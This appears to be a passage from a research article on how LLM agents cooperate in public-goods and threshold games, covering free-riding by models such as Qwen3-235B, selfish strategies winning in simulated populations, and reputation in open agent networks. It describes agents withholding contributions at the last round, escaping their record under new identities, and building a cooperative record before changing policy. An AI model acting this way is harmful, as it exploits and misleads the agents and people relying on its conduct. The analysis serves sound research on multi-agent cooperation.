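Some models adapted more than others. When five scripted partners always contributed 4, the group reached its target without the model's help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing once the target was safe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly stopped. Grok 4.20 contributed another 16.2 units on average after that point, though they could no longer help.

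Free-riding could also hurt the free-rider. Groups of six Geminis reached the target in every game, usually with each contributing exactly 2 per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, when it was too late for the others to respond.

If the five Geminis contribute 20 units each and Qwen contributes 18, the group falls 2 units short of the target. At p = 0.9, each Gemini can then expect to keep 2 units and Qwen 2.2. Qwen earns more than its partners, but it would have kept 20 if it had contributed the missing 2 units. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still reach the target with the same partner because they contributed slightly more than their fair share.

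### Which agents people would copy

Huynh and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate populations in which agents copy those that earn more. When the population is a single group of six, Qwen does best because it contributes less than its partners. At p = 0.9, the resulting groups reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if one picked a model at random. In a population of 30, where agents meet in random groups of six, Gemini does best at moderate and high risk. Agents there also compare themselves with members of other groups, so a model that often makes its own group fail looks less successful.

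In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, translated the strategies into code, and simulated 512 users who copy more successful users. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

Their public-goods game suggests why. Contributing costs 1 unit and produces 2, which the whole group shares, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Unlike Qwen, free-riders in this game don't risk causing a collapse by withholding a single contribution, so their advantage is more secure. The "collective" agents had instructions to be altruistic or prosocial, not specifically to universalize.

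### Conditions in open agent networks

In an open network, agents from different developers meet without shared control over who takes part. Whether universalizers can protect themselves there depends partly on what they can see of other agents' behavior. The agents in GovSim and in Huynh and colleagues' game could see each other's past actions, while Willis and colleagues' agents saw only how many others had cooperated. Willis and colleagues assume that even users typically don't know their own assistant's exact strategy, although a developer could inspect the code before release.

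An agent that recognized its partner's model but couldn't read the partner's instructions would have only weak evidence of the partner's type. In the game without risk, Huynh and colleagues added an instruction that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered. Average contributions fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini, though Grok's barely changed.

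Developers can publish what they intend their models to do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Other developers can learn something from such a document about how a model is likely to behave, but not what instructions a particular user has added.

When an operator runs many copies of one model, matching may be assortative because the copies can reason alike, but an agent that serves the public can't count on this. Agents can also make matching less random by choosing their partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), self-interested Q-learners learned to play tit for tat when they could choose their partners and to always defect when they met at random. But high assortativity isn't always necessary, since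 Gemini did well in random groups where free-riding could cause a collapse.

Agents can choose partners by their conduct only if they can connect that conduct to a lasting identity. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents new labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation under its name. If new identities are easy to get, a free-rider can escape its record in the same way. It could also exploit the period before a group reacts. GPT-4o-mini overfished in its first month and then accepted a limit, but an agent that kept rejoining under new names could overfish each time it rejoined.

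An agent's policy can change even if its identity doesn't. Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's strategies with 400 examples, and the instruction about cash payoffs required no retraining. So a developer or user could let an agent build a cooperative record and then change how it behaves. A good record can also mislead when the policy hasn't changed, as it did for Qwen's partners in the tenth round.
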